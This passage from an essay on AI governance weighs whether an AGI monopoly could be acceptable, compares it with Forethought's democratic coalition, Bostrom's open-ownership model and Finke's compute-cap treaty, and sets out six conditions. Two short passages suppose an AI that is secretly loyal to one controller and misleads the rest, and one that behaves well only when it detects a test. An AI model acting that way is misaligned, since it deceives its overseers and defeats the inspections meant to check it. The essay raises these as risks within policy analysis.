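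The calculation adds everyone's losses together, but some people would lose far more than others. The holder's leaders would hardly suffer from their own tyranny, so for them t is close to zero and the monopoly looks attractive. People in an excluded country might put t above 1. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues considered AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI's risks, but gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for preventing those risks. So the people best placed to create a monopoly would not be the ones most exposed if it went wrong.

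Nozick's view of rights rules out adding up different people's gains and losses in this way. Someone with a less strict view of rights might accept the calculation but insist that the people who gave up the technology agree to the trade or receive compensation.

### Six conditions

The comparison suggests six conditions for an acceptable monopoly. All six would have to be met after the monopolist had pulled ahead, when others would be least able to enforce them.

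First, someone has to demonstrate the danger from rivals, since the result depends so heavily on it. Independent testers might show that several developers could soon build systems capable of causing disasters that nobody could contain. But later, only the holder would have the strongest systems, so outsiders could not easily check its claim that the danger remained.

Governments also need good reason to believe that no milder remedy, such as liability, inspections or an enforced ban, would be enough. Even if they are right at first, a milder remedy might be enough ten years later. By then the holder might have hired its former rivals' best researchers, and a return to several regulated developers could be impossible.

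To reduce the chance of war, rivals need assurances they can check. Patell and Guest suggest depositing chips abroad as one option. But if the holder's AI helped it build new data centers elsewhere, the holder might no longer care about losing the old ones.

The body that holds the AI has to divide control among its members, so that no one person or government can run, copy or change the system alone. This makes a coup harder, but the people sharing control would probably all rely on the same AI for advice. If it were secretly loyal to one of them, it could mislead the rest.

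Outside inspectors should check the system's safety and the conduct of the people running it. Their own AI would probably be weaker than the system they were inspecting, and that system might behave well only when it detected a test. The holder could give the inspectors AI as strong as its own, but would then lose its complete monopoly.

Finally, the monopoly needs an end date or an exit test to limit how long a mistake could last. In a post for Econlib (2005), Caplan argued that totalitarian states have to expose their future leaders to outside ideas to keep up with freer rivals, and that this weakens the leaders' commitment to the system. A worldwide monopolist would have no such rivals, so its later leaders might see less reason to give up power on the agreed date. An exit test could also fail if the monopolist supplied the evidence for it.

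### A temporary coalition of democracies

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage and so become a world government. It argues that this possibility makes a temporary project run by several democracies more attractive, but does not claim that such a project is the best choice overall.

A companion note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), includes a draft treaty. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The United States would have 52% of the votes, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. Each founder could shut down the project's data centers with a kill switch. The project would also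 encrypt its model and divide it among the founders, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it.

This is a fairly strong division of control. If the American government tried to seize the model, it would need the help of five of the eight other founders. If it had an independent 10% chance of winning over each one, its chance of getting at least five would be about 0.04%. But if advanced AI helped it persuade or threaten them and raised each chance to 60%, its chance of getting at least five would be about 59%.

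The voting rules are weaker. Companies could buy up to 23% of the project's shares, but those shares would carry no votes. If companies bought the full 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 68% of the votes. That would give it a two-thirds majority by itself, and only the rule about founders, which the draft treaty leaves out, would restrain it.

Countries outside the project would receive a share of the profits, limited access to its AI and a promise to respect their sovereignty if they did not train frontier models. China could join, though not as a founder. Forethought reasons that moving control from one person to a coalition representing 100 million is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while including all 8 billion people adds only one or two more. That may be a reasonable way to think about the diversity of values among those in control, but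 the billions of people who would have no vote if the coalition mistreated them count for little in it.

The members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. The draft does not say what happens if they fail to agree, and the United States would have a majority of the votes in the meantime.

Intelsat, a consortium that governments founded in the 1960s to run a global satellite network, is a precedent for such a handover (MacAskill and Hadshar, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, 2025). Under the interim agreements of 1964, the United States had 60.1% of the votes. It had promised to renegotiate, and the agreements that took effect in 1973 capped its share at 40%. But the United States needed other countries' consent, because the network was useless without ground stations there. MacAskill and Hadshar think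 the United States depends on its allies even more for AI. That dependence might end once AI could replace whatever the allies supplied.

### Ownership open to the world

Under the model in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025), one or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy their shares. A rival government that owned shares in a company would profit from its success and have less reason to sabotage it. The US government would promise not to nationalize the company. To make this promise credible, the company could place some data centers abroad and give foreign governments cryptographic keys. If enough of those governments stopped sending approval, the data centers would shut down.

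Bostrom takes no side on whether there should be one company or several. With several companies, his model is close to the present arrangement and a milder remedy than a monopoly. In the single-company version, governments might limit competitors' access to chips and let the favored company buy those competitors.

Wide ownership would not guarantee wide control. Bostrom's example includes shares with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. If the founders owned 1% of the shares, each with 1,000 votes, and everyone else had one vote per share, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer to spread voting rights widely as well.

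The protections against nationalization could also make it harder for a government to take over a company that had become dangerous. The government could still regulate the company or order it to stop development, but Bostrom accepts that ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI advanced very quickly. Much would then depend on the judgment and values of the few people in charge. Bostrom sets no end date for the model, which he intends mainly for the period before superintelligence.

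### An agreement designed to end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how countries should end an agreement that caps the computation used for training. Finke grades seven kinds of exit condition on how accurately they reflect the danger, how easy they are to verify, how well they preserve sovereignty and whether they have worked before. None does well on all four. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it arrives whether or not AI has become safe. Progress in safety research reflects the danger better but is harder to measure. If the limits ended after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted them to continue could cause an accident.

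Finke also examined major weapons and environmental treaties and found none that specified what had to be achieved before the treaty ended. The treaties mainly set out how a member can leave.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data center.

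| Condition | Forethought's coalition | Bostrom's model | Finke's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated danger | Not required | Not required | Assumes that members already see AI as comparable to nuclear war |
| No milder remedy | Tentatively prefers the project to regulated companies | The version with several companies is a milder remedy | Is itself a milder remedy |
| Assurances for rivals | Shares of profit and promises about sovereignty | Shares, data centers abroad and shutdown keys | All members accept the same cap |
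| Divided control | Votes, kill switches and a divided model | Shareholders and the host government | No single holder |
| Outside inspection | Oversight by members only | Government oversight, possibly from inside the company | Relies on checks that others have proposed |
| End date or exit test | New terms within five years of AGI or by 2045 | None | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |

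Finke's five years may be too short. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not leave enough time to make superintelligence safe, so they would prepare for a halt lasting decades. If the halt ended too early, countries would return to the race, but none should have gained a decisive strategic advantage in the meantime.

An AI monopoly with the same end date would leave its holder with the strongest models, most of the chips and five years of experience that nobody else had. Its former rivals could compete but might never catch up. For the monopoly to end in practice, the holder would have to share its technology or destroy it. Sharing it would bring back the danger from many developers, unless safety research had succeeded by then. If the holder destroyed it, inspectors would have to confirm that no copy had been kept.
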